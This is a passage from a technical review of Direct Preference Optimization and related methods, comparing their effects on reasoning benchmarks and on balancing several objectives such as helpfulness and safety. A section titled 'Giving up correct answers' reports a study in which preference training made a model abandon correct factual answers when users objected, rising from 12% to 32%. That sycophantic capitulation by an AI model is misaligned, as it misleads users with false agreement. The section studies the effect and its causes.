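The early evidence of harm concerns accuracy. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on mathematics problems in one experiment and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, in another. They then trained the model for one pass on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, which have little to do with either task.

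| Test | After fine-tuning | Then DPO | Then IPO | Then MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |

MPO, the method the paper proposes, has no reference model and keeps training the model to imitate the fine-tuning data while also training it on the preference pairs. This largely prevented the losses in reasoning, which suggests that the model was forgetting skills it was no longer trained on. DPO's infinite target margin is not a good explanation, because IPO, which has a finite one, did slightly worse than DPO on both mathematics tests.

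Another experiment in the same paper supports the forgetting explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the preferred dialogue answers instead, DPO on the same dialogue data raised its HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0%. This model had no special HellaSwag training to forget. The paper lacks a run that continued with ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogue data, which might have reduced the model's mathematical ability as much as DPO did.

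Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a bigger drop in a newer model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO on ordinary user requests, using a reward model to choose the better answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained the same starting model with the same loss on mathematics problems instead, accuracy rose to 58.7%, and a mixture of both kinds of prompt raised it to 57.3%. The choice of prompts and rewards therefore made a difference of 24 points between training on user requests and training on mathematics.

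### One label for a whole solution

A more specific objection is that a single label on a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. DPO gives every token of an answer the same weight. If a rejected solution has 40 lines and the only mistake is in line 30, DPO pushes down the probability of the 29 correct lines before it as hard as that of the mistake.

If the chosen and rejected solutions start with the same 29 lines, word for word, the increase and decrease in those lines' probability cancel exactly. The problem comes from the lines after line 30, which may be almost the same in both solutions. Training makes them more probable after the correct line 30 and less probable after the wrong one. Those two contexts differ by perhaps one number, and a network that doesn't distinguish them will make the correct ending less probable too.

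This is one way chosen answers can become less probable during training. The developers of the Smaug models introduced DPO-Positive in 2024 to prevent this drop, which they found was worst when the two answers in a pair were nearly identical. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, from the same year, paired correct and incorrect solutions written by the model itself and repeated the process over several rounds. It also added an imitation term to the DPO loss, which it found mattered for accuracy.

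The imitation term doesn't always help. Lanchantin and colleagues added one to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit. They say this is because the probability of the chosen answers did not fall much in their runs. The term may therefore fix a problem that frequent sampling of new answers largely avoids.

GRPO also gives a whole solution a single score, so coarse feedback can't fully explain any gap between the methods. GRPO benefits from repetition. If a harmless step appears equally often in correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel over many samples, while the step that causes failures keeps becoming less likely. A fixed dataset with one pair per problem allows little of this averaging within a problem, but online DPO allows more because it keeps drawing new pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried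 pairing every correct answer in a group with every incorrect one, but this did no better than choosing one pair at random.

Step-level versions of DPO give more precise feedback. They start both answers from the same correct partial solution and compare only what comes next, so the label refers to one step. This requires a person or a program to find the first mistake in each solution.

Segment-level versions divide the answer into larger parts. Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, used GPT-4.1 to recast each answer in a set of Math Stack Exchange preferences as a restatement of the question, a chain of reasoning and a final answer. HiPO computes a separate margin for each segment and one for the whole answer, then adds up the weighted losses:

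loss = sum over parts k of  wₖ · ( −log σ( marginₖ ) )

A developer can raise the weight on reasoning if the model reasons badly, or on the restatement if it misreads questions. Kachroo and colleagues trained two models in three rounds, putting the most weight on the restatement in the first round, on the reasoning in the second, and on both in the third. The table shows accuracy after the last round.

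| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: before | DPO | HiPO | Llama 3.1 8B: before | DPO | HiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2% | 77.8% | 90.1% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| MATH-500 | 60.1% | 60.9% | 66.5% | 47.1% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 58.6% | 57.5% | 61.1% | 46.0% | 44.7% | 46.4% |
| Minerva | 48.3% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

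DPO changed scores little here, apart from a drop on AIME, which has only 30 problems. HiPO's gain on GSM8K is large for Qwen, but its results on the harder tests are mixed. The comparison also favours HiPO, since its training data included GPT-4.1's reorganised versions of the answers and DPO's did not. HiPO also doesn't solve the problem of locating mistakes, because it assumes that every segment of the preferred answer is better than the matching segment of the other. Sound reasoning in the rejected answer therefore still counts as bad, even if the only mistake is an arithmetic slip at the end. Kachroo and colleagues did find that training on the final-answer segment alone was harmful, lowering Qwen's average accuracy by 6.3 points.

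### Learning from the difference between two models

The best evidence that DPO can improve reasoning comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their data, code and intermediate versions. The team used DPO on Olmo 3 Think, the versions that reason before answering, to improve ability rather than tone or manners.

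They took the idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a model learns from the gap in quality between the two answers in a preference pair. The chosen answer doesn't have to be good enough to imitate, as long as it is better than the rejected one in a useful way.

The formula Pan and colleagues derived for DPO's optimum shows how this can work. Suppose a student model checks its arithmetic in 60% of its solutions, the model that writes the chosen answers does so in 50%, and the model that writes the rejected answers does so in 20%. Imitating the chosen answers would lower the student's rate towards 50%. But the odds of checking are 1 to 1 in the chosen answers and 1 to 4 in the rejected ones, a ratio of 4. If the answers differ in no other respect, DPO's optimum at β = 1 multiplies the student's odds by 4, from 1.5 to 6, so the student checks 86% of its solutions,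 more than either of the models that wrote the answers.

The researchers tested this on Tülu 3 8B, an earlier open model, after its fine-tuning stage. Its developers had used strong models to help build the original preference data, and the chosen answers were much better than anything a small model could write. The researchers replaced this data with pairs written entirely by small models. When Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official one. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote them, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, even though Llama 3.2 3B is worse at GSM8K than the model being trained.

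This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which better chosen answers helped a lot and a narrower gap between chosen and rejected answers did little harm. The two studies measured different things, however. Pan and colleagues judged answers to everyday instructions, and when they improved the chosen answers while keeping the worst rejected ones, they also widened the gap.

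For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues collected preference pairs for 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, both with full reasoning traces. To test whether the contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered, the researchers compared DPO on the pairs with further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

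| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Then fine-tuned on chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Then trained with DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

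Imitating the chosen answers made the model worse on all ten tests, whereas DPO improved it on seven. The harm from imitation is surprising because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, is much stronger than the student. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that its answers were weaker than the material the student had already imitated. The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn something from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers that it can't learn from imitation. It doesn't show that chosen answers from a weak model are enough to train a reasoning model, because these came from a strong model.

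The finished models show a similar pattern. In the next table, OMEGA is a set of math problems, ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and the last column for each model size gives the score after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Test | 7B: fine-tuned | DPO | RL | 32B: fine-tuned | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
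| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

DPO improved most of the reasoning scores at both sizes, and on AIME 2025 it contributed more than the first round of reinforcement learning. The exception was the smaller model's MATH score, which fell two points. Repeated runs of that test typically vary by about 0.25 points, so the drop is too large to be chance. But extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps on the larger model, to make Olmo 3.1, raised the AIME 2025 score further, from 72.5 to 78.1.

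### Whether DPO leaves less to explore

Ettinger and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from Meta's announcement. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, once directly after fine-tuning and once after DPO.

| Training stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 |
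| Fine-tuning, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 |

The route through DPO ended higher on eight of the ten tests and at most half a point lower on the other two. DPO lowered the model's entropy, making its word choices more predictable, as expected from Meta's account. But it also raised pass@k on AIME, meaning the model could solve more problems when given several attempts. The drop in entropy alone therefore didn't show that DPO had damaged exploration.

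This counts against Meta's claim as a general rule, but it does not show that Meta was wrong about its own models. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, and Meta used different data for every stage. The Olmo comparison also used only one run of each kind, and 1,000 steps is fairly short. On tests such as AIME 2025, the model that skipped DPO nearly caught up, so a longer run might have removed DPO's advantage. If DPO narrows a model in a way that only matters late in reinforcement learning, this experiment would not have shown it.

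### Missing reasoning and misrouted tokens

When a model is trained in several stages, damage from another stage can easily be mistaken for an effect of DPO. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese and measured how much reasoning remained after each stage. They found that the loss came from fine-tuning rather than DPO. They had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's training examples so that it could also answer without reasoning, and afterwards it left its reasoning empty in 64.5% of its answers.

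The researchers then used DPO to restore the reasoning. They sampled four answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, had another language model score them, and paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. Fine-tuning had cut the smaller model's reasoning on eight test prompts from 3,743 tokens in total to 211, and DPO raised it to 2,652. The model's average accuracy on a benchmark of Hong Kong knowledge and language had dropped from 69.5 to 49.0, and DPO raised it to 59.2, recovering about half of the loss.

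DPO also made the model less likely to answer in the required format. Cheng and colleagues had required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, and their selection rule did not consider whether an answer followed instructions. Models taking the benchmark are supposed to give only the letter of the correct option. The share of answers that were a bare letter fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after it, and to 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3% to 77.4% because 29 of its 84 answers did not begin with a letter. A reader who saw only the score might have concluded that DPO had weakened the model's legal reasoning.

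*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of failure. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Most of its layers have 64 experts and use six of them per token, along with two that are always active. Developers usually add load balancing during training, which adjusts the router so that no expert goes unused.

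When Liu and colleagues applied DPO to a fine-tuned mixture-of-experts model, using the Olmo 3 preference pairs, its accuracy fell. The same recipe had not harmed a dense model, which has no separate experts. They suspected load balancing, because they had set it up for much higher learning rates. DPO's learning rate was about 1,250 times lower than fine-tuning's, so the balancing adjustments could reshuffle tokens among experts while the rest of the network barely changed. The router's first choice of expert differed from the fine-tuned model's for 54% of tokens with balancing on, compared with 5% with it off.

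Switching it off also fixed the accuracy problem, and DPO now raised the average over twelve tests from 71.6 to 72.7. AIME 2025 rose from 71.4 to 73.2, GPQA from 59.4 to 62.7 and LiveCodeBench from 48.7 to 53.4, while AIME 2024 hardly changed. The original drop therefore came from a fault in how the developers had combined DPO with the router, but it would have looked like evidence against DPO if they had stopped testing after seeing it.

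IFEval, by contrast, fell from 81.5 to 77.1. It also fell after DPO in both sizes of Olmo 3 Think, and CantoneseLLM v2 lost some of its ability to follow formatting instructions. In these models, DPO on reasoning traces repeatedly made instruction following less exact, while most reasoning scores held steady or improved. Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE with GRPO on instruction following alone, IFEval rose from 77.1 to 84.1 but AIME 2025 fell from 73.2 to 65.2. To do well on both, they needed a further stage that merged the specialist with the DPO model.

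### Giving up correct answers

Standard tests ask each question once, so they don't measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace. They gave it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong, using 11 different wordings. The fine-tuned model switched to an incorrect answer 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

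Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs, which make up almost half of the model's preference data. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Another part, almost as large, came from 23 models, with GPT-4.1 selecting the better and worse answers. Training on that part alone produced less than half of the increase.

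None of the pairs explicitly rewards giving in. Only 4% contain more than one turn of conversation, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. The explanation is the same as for why the student checked its work more often than its teachers. DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, useful or not, and Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

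The evidence points to learning from contrasts in general, not to DPO's particular loss. Six other preference losses, including IPO, produced at least as much sycophantic agreement as DPO, while fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious examples, but this didn't help much because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. In practice, a developer using delta learning needs to know how else the two teachers differ, and choosing them for the size of their gap in ability doesn't show this.

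### Offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO

Claims that reinforcement learning reasons better than DPO often rest on comparisons in which reinforcement learning has both a different loss and fresher data. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these two factors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they updated the model that generated the training answers to the latest parameters. In offline training they never updated it, so every answer came from the starting model. In online training they updated it after every step, and in semi-online training after every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

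For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and DPO used one correct and one incorrect solution chosen at random. If a problem's solutions were all correct or all wrong, training skipped it. For everyday requests, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO used the best and the worst. GRPO used the same scores directly. The last two columns of the table are scores for everyday requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

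| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
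| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally, and DPO matched them even when the model generating its answers was updated only every 100 steps. Using recently generated answers therefore mattered much more than the choice between the two losses. The offline answers came from the starting model, so they were less useful because they became out of date as the model changed, not because their style was unfamiliar.

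On everyday requests, the gap between offline and online training was wider, and whether online DPO or GRPO scored higher depended on the judge. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher with GPT-4o as the judge (54.3 to 50.4), but online DPO scored higher with an older version of GPT-4 (62.8 to 59.1).

In the same experiments, entropy fell sharply on mathematics under online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, so this loss of exploration is not specific to DPO. Entropy fell less on everyday requests. It appeared not to fall in the offline runs, but it was measured on answers from the unchanged starting model, so this doesn't show whether the trained model's entropy fell. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for high entropy but could not keep entropy stable throughout training.

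In online DPO, answers sometimes collapsed to a very short length during mathematics training if the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell too. This is the clearest case of DPO shortening a model's working. Updating the reference model along with the model being trained reduced the risk. DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly, which the researchers made less common by changing an optimiser setting. On everyday requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

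It is uncertain how far these results extend to current reasoning models. Lanchantin and colleagues used one small starting model and fairly short solutions, while Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Their standard errors cover repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training runs. They also used each batch of answers for only one GRPO update. Still, they compared the methods directly and controlled the main variables, and their results give no reason to think that DPO's loss is worse for mathematics when the answers are recent.

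### DPO's place in current recipes

Even so, leading recipes for reasoning models have largely dropped DPO. Ettinger and colleagues noted in 2025 that most recent work on such models had skipped preference training, with SmolLM3 as an exception. Some developers relied on fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale GRPO, and many others followed with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish full recipes for their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether they still use some DPO.

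Reinforcement learning needs no preference pairs when a program can check answers, and it keeps the training answers up to date as the model changes. Both advantages are substantial even if DPO does no damage to reasoning, so the shift to reinforcement learning does not mean that developers found DPO harmful to it.

Open projects still use DPO, mostly as a stage before reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and CantoneseLLM v2. This is partly because DPO takes less compute. DPO took 14 GPU-hours for the smaller CantoneseLLM model and 115 for the larger one, while reinforcement learning took 441 and 1,256. During reinforcement learning on the larger Olmo 3 Think model, 20 of the 28 machines were used only to generate answers, and the other eight were used to train the model on them.

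## What balancing several objectives requires

The objection that DPO handles only one objective is easiest to see with an example. Suppose three answers to the same question have these scores out of ten:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

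Scalarisation combines several scores into one number, most commonly with a weighted sum. B ranks first when helpfulness and safety have equal weights. A overtakes B once the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.625, as it does with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety.

When an annotator marks B as better than A, the label doesn't show how they weighed helpfulness against safety. Even someone who knew all the scores could infer only that the annotator gave helpfulness a weight below 0.625, or followed some other rule, such as rejecting any answer with a safety score under 5. DPO trains that unknown trade-off into the model. A developer who later wants more helpfulness has to relabel the pairs and train again.

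### Pooling labels that disagree

One alternative is to collect labels for each goal separately and train on all of them together. If the two goals give the same pair opposite labels, the labels cancel, and training keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers. If three safety labels favour one answer for every helpfulness label that favours the other, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the safer answer. The balance between goals therefore depends on how many labels each dataset happens to contain.

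Labels for different objectives commonly conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, took 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had compared for quality and added a conciseness label that always favored the shorter summary. The two labels favored different summaries in 60% of the pairs. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, report that in 40% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, the preferred answer is no less harmful than the other.

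Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of conflicting pairs by taking a model already trained for harmlessness and training it further on different parts of a helpfulness dataset.

| Further training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs on which the two goals conflict | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only pairs on which the two goals agree | 91.0% | 43.4% |

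Training on the conflicting pairs alone reduced harmlessness more than training on the full dataset, so the amount of data can't explain the drop. But removing those pairs also removed most of the gain in helpfulness. Every pair among answers A, B and C conflicts, so this filter would leave nothing to train on. Training only on pairs where the goals agree gives a model no guidance on what to do when they compete.

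In many datasets, each pair has a label for only one goal. In one part of Anthropic's dialogue data, for example, people chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. These labels are again one-sided, so DPO's loss keeps pushing for more helpfulness on some prompts and more harmlessness on others. The annotator knew which goal applied, but the model is not given this information, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They trained a reward model on both parts of the data. It gave each answer a range of possible scores, instead of the single score given by an ordinary reward model or DPO's implicit reward, and could detect where the two goals conflicted.

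### Weighted losses and weighted rewards

A developer who knows which goal each label refers to can weight the goals explicitly. The weights can go in two natural places, which lead to different models.

Suppose answer a beats answer b with probability 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.30 on safety, and both goals have a weight of one half. With m for the margin, weighting the two DPO losses gives

loss = −½ · [ 0.99 · log σ(m) + 0.01 · log σ(−m) ] − ½ · [ 0.30 · log σ(m) + 0.70 · log σ(−m) ]

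= −0.645 · log σ(m) − 0.355 · log σ(−m)

This is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair in which response a wins 64.5% of the time. It is lowest when the margin m is about 0.60, where σ(m) = 0.645. Weighting the losses therefore averages the win probabilities.

To weight the rewards instead, first turn each probability into a reward gap using the Bradley-Terry model:

helpfulness: log( 0.99 / 0.01 ) = 4.595

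safety: log( 0.30 / 0.70 ) = −0.847

The average gap is 1.874, and σ(1.874) is about 0.867. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β = 1, the optimal model writes answer a 64.5% of the time under weighted losses and 86.7% of the time under weighted rewards.

The two methods can favour different answers. If we treat the scores of A and B in the opening example as rewards, with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the weighted rewards are 6.2 for A and 6.4 for B, which favours B. But A beats B 95.3% of the time on helpfulness and 0.7% of the time on safety, for a weighted average of 57.4%, so weighted losses favour A. B's lead of 5 points on safety counts for little more than A's lead of 3 on helpfulness, because both probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

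Weighted rewards match the usual goal of RLHF with several reward models, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a version of DPO around them. They aren't right in every case, because a reward gap estimated from comparisons reflects how consistently people pick the same answer, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone can tell which of two answers is shorter, so conciseness may get a huge reward gap even if users barely care about it. If the labels for one goal are unanimous, its gap is infinite and overrides every other goal at any positive weight. Weighted losses limit each goal's influence, but they can't distinguish a large advantage from an overwhelming one.

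### Separate signals and a rule for combining them

These problems suggest that balancing several objectives requires a separate signal for each objective, a rule for combining the signals, an optimiser that can handle conflicting gradients, a way to change the balance later, and measurements on every objective.

The signals don't all have to be human labels. Chen, Li and colleagues computed conciseness from length, and a program can check whether code passes its tests. In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) pointed out that user preferences may not reflect some of a developer's goals at all, such as a particular reading level. They also proved that pairwise labels are inefficient for conveying a full ranking. Sorting eight answers can require at least 16 comparisons, whereas eight reliable scores are enough.

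The rule for combining signals determines which answer is best, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on helpfulness | A |
| Most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 5 | B |
| Most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 8 | C |
| Prefer an answer only if it is at least as good on every objective | No choice |

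A minimum level for an objective can be easier to interpret than a weight. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ask what an instruction such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. They propose maximising one objective while keeping the others above set levels. The developer still has to choose those levels, and the problem has no solution if a level is set higher than any model can reach.

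The last rule in the table avoids choosing a trade-off. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to programs that must pass several tests. Training ranks one program above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If neither program meets that condition, training leaves the two unranked. The rule works well when some attainable answer satisfies every requirement, but it gives no way to choose when helpfulness and safety compete, as they do for A, B and C.

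### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can miss

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. A, B and C are all on it, because switching from any of them to another lowers the score on at least one objective. An answer with scores of (5, 6) would not be on it, because B scores higher on both objectives.

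A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on the front, but there may be points on the front that it can't select with any weights. Suppose B scored (5, 5) instead of (6, 7). Neither A nor C would dominate it, but no weights would put it first, because B's weighted total is always 5 and either A's or C's is always at least 5.5. Tchebycheff scalarisation can find such points because it picks the answer with the smallest maximum weighted shortfall from the best available score on each objective. With equal weights, it picks B, which is at most 4 points below the best score of 9 on either objective, while A and C are each 7 points below it on one.

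If a model may choose at random, it can write A half the time and C half the time, averaging 5.5 on both objectives, which is better than the weaker version of B. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that when a model may choose its actions at random, every point on the Pareto front of average scores maximises some weighted sum. If the model must always choose the same action in the same situation, some points may not maximise any weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) similarly concluded that the points found by weighted sums are enough if random choice is allowed or if users' own priorities take the form of a weighted sum.

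Language models normally sample their answers, which weakens this objection to weighted sums. The objection still matters if each answer has to meet a standard. A model that alternates between A and C has an average safety score of 5.5, but half its answers score 2, and someone who asks a dangerous question could get one of those. The objection also applies when a developer removes the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next token. Finally, the proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of behaviours, which a real network may not be able to do.

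A toy experiment by Agnihotri and colleagues shows the difference. They trained models with DPO on three kinds of data: labels for one objective, pairs where two objectives agreed, and labels from a weighted sum. They reported that all three missed large parts of the front. In one of their two settings, when the input is 0, an output y between 0 and 1 scores y² on one objective and −log(1 + y) on the other. No single output beats another on both objectives, so every value of y is on the front for single outputs, but a weighted sum always selects 0 or 1. Choosing 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise gives the same average score as y = 0.5 on the first objective and a better one on the second, −0.17 instead of −0.41. In the other setting, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum, so a developer could reach the missing trade-offs by changing the weights.

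Weighted sums can also be hard to control. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which one action scores (0.2, 0.8) and another (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two actions has the same weighted sum, but any change in the weights makes it optimal to always choose one action. The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO makes this shift more gradual. If the reference model chooses each action half the time and β = 0.1, changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6 raises the optimal probability of the first action from 50% to 77%.

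### Conflicting gradients

Even with well-chosen weights, a training step can improve one objective at the expense of another when it could have improved both. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient that improves helpfulness is (4, 0) while the gradient that improves safety is (−1, 1). A step along their average, (1.5, 0.5), improves helpfulness but makes safety worse, because the helpfulness gradient is larger. A small step in the direction (1, 2) would improve both.

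Chen, Li and colleagues make this argument against weighted DPO losses and look for such shared directions at every step. A shared direction doesn't always exist. If a pair has opposite labels for two objectives, its two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any step that helps one objective on that pair hurts the other. A shared direction then has to come from other pairs, or from differences in how far training has already moved each pair's margin.

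A model is at a Pareto-critical point when no small change can improve every objective at once. Chen, Li and colleagues proved that any point their method converges to is Pareto-critical, and that the weighted loss has a gradient of zero there, so plain training on the weighted loss can stop at the same points. Their method may still reach a better point or make more progress in a limited number of steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee either.

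Work on training one network for several tasks also gives reason to doubt that conflicting gradients need a special optimiser. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found little relation between final performance and how often the gradients of different tasks pointed in opposing directions. Neither study concerns preference training, where conflicts may be more direct because the same two answers can have opposite labels. Still, a developer should compare any specialised optimiser with a well-tuned weighted sum.

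### Changing the balance and measuring the result

Different users may want different trade-offs, and a developer may revise a trade-off after release. Training a separate model for each set of weights soon becomes impractical, since three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes two approaches that need fewer models. One is to train a model for each objective and then combine the three by averaging either their parameters or their next-token predictions, although training never optimises the intermediate trade-offs directly. The other is to train a single model that takes the weights in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

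A single model has to be trained on many different weightings of the objectives, and Lee and colleagues found that the choice of weightings matters. Training mostly on balanced weightings worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the model lose most of its range of trade-offs, and training on more extreme weightings restored that range.

A developer has to measure each objective separately to know whether the balance is right. Yamashita and colleagues showed this with a small programming task. A program had to handle the numbers from 1 to 60, printing one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a combined word for multiples of both. Only 33 is a multiple of both. When the reward was the share of correct outputs, GRPO produced programs that were right on 98.07% of the numbers on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly, so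 almost none of them met the full specification.

Evaluations should also measure how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. Zhou and colleagues treat this distance, measured as KL divergence, as an extra objective when they compare methods, because a slightly higher reward may not be worth moving much further from the reference model.

### Annotators who disagree

Pooling labels from people with different preferences raises much the same problem as pooling labels for different goals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In a sample of these cases, the most common cause was disagreement over how long and detailed the answer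 should be, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Much of the disagreement was therefore about taste or the meaning of the request, and flipping or removing the minority's labels in those cases would not correct a mistake.

Reward models trained on these data scored one answer clearly higher than the other whether or not annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not solve this. Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO, but DPO's loss is based on the same Bradley-Terry model.

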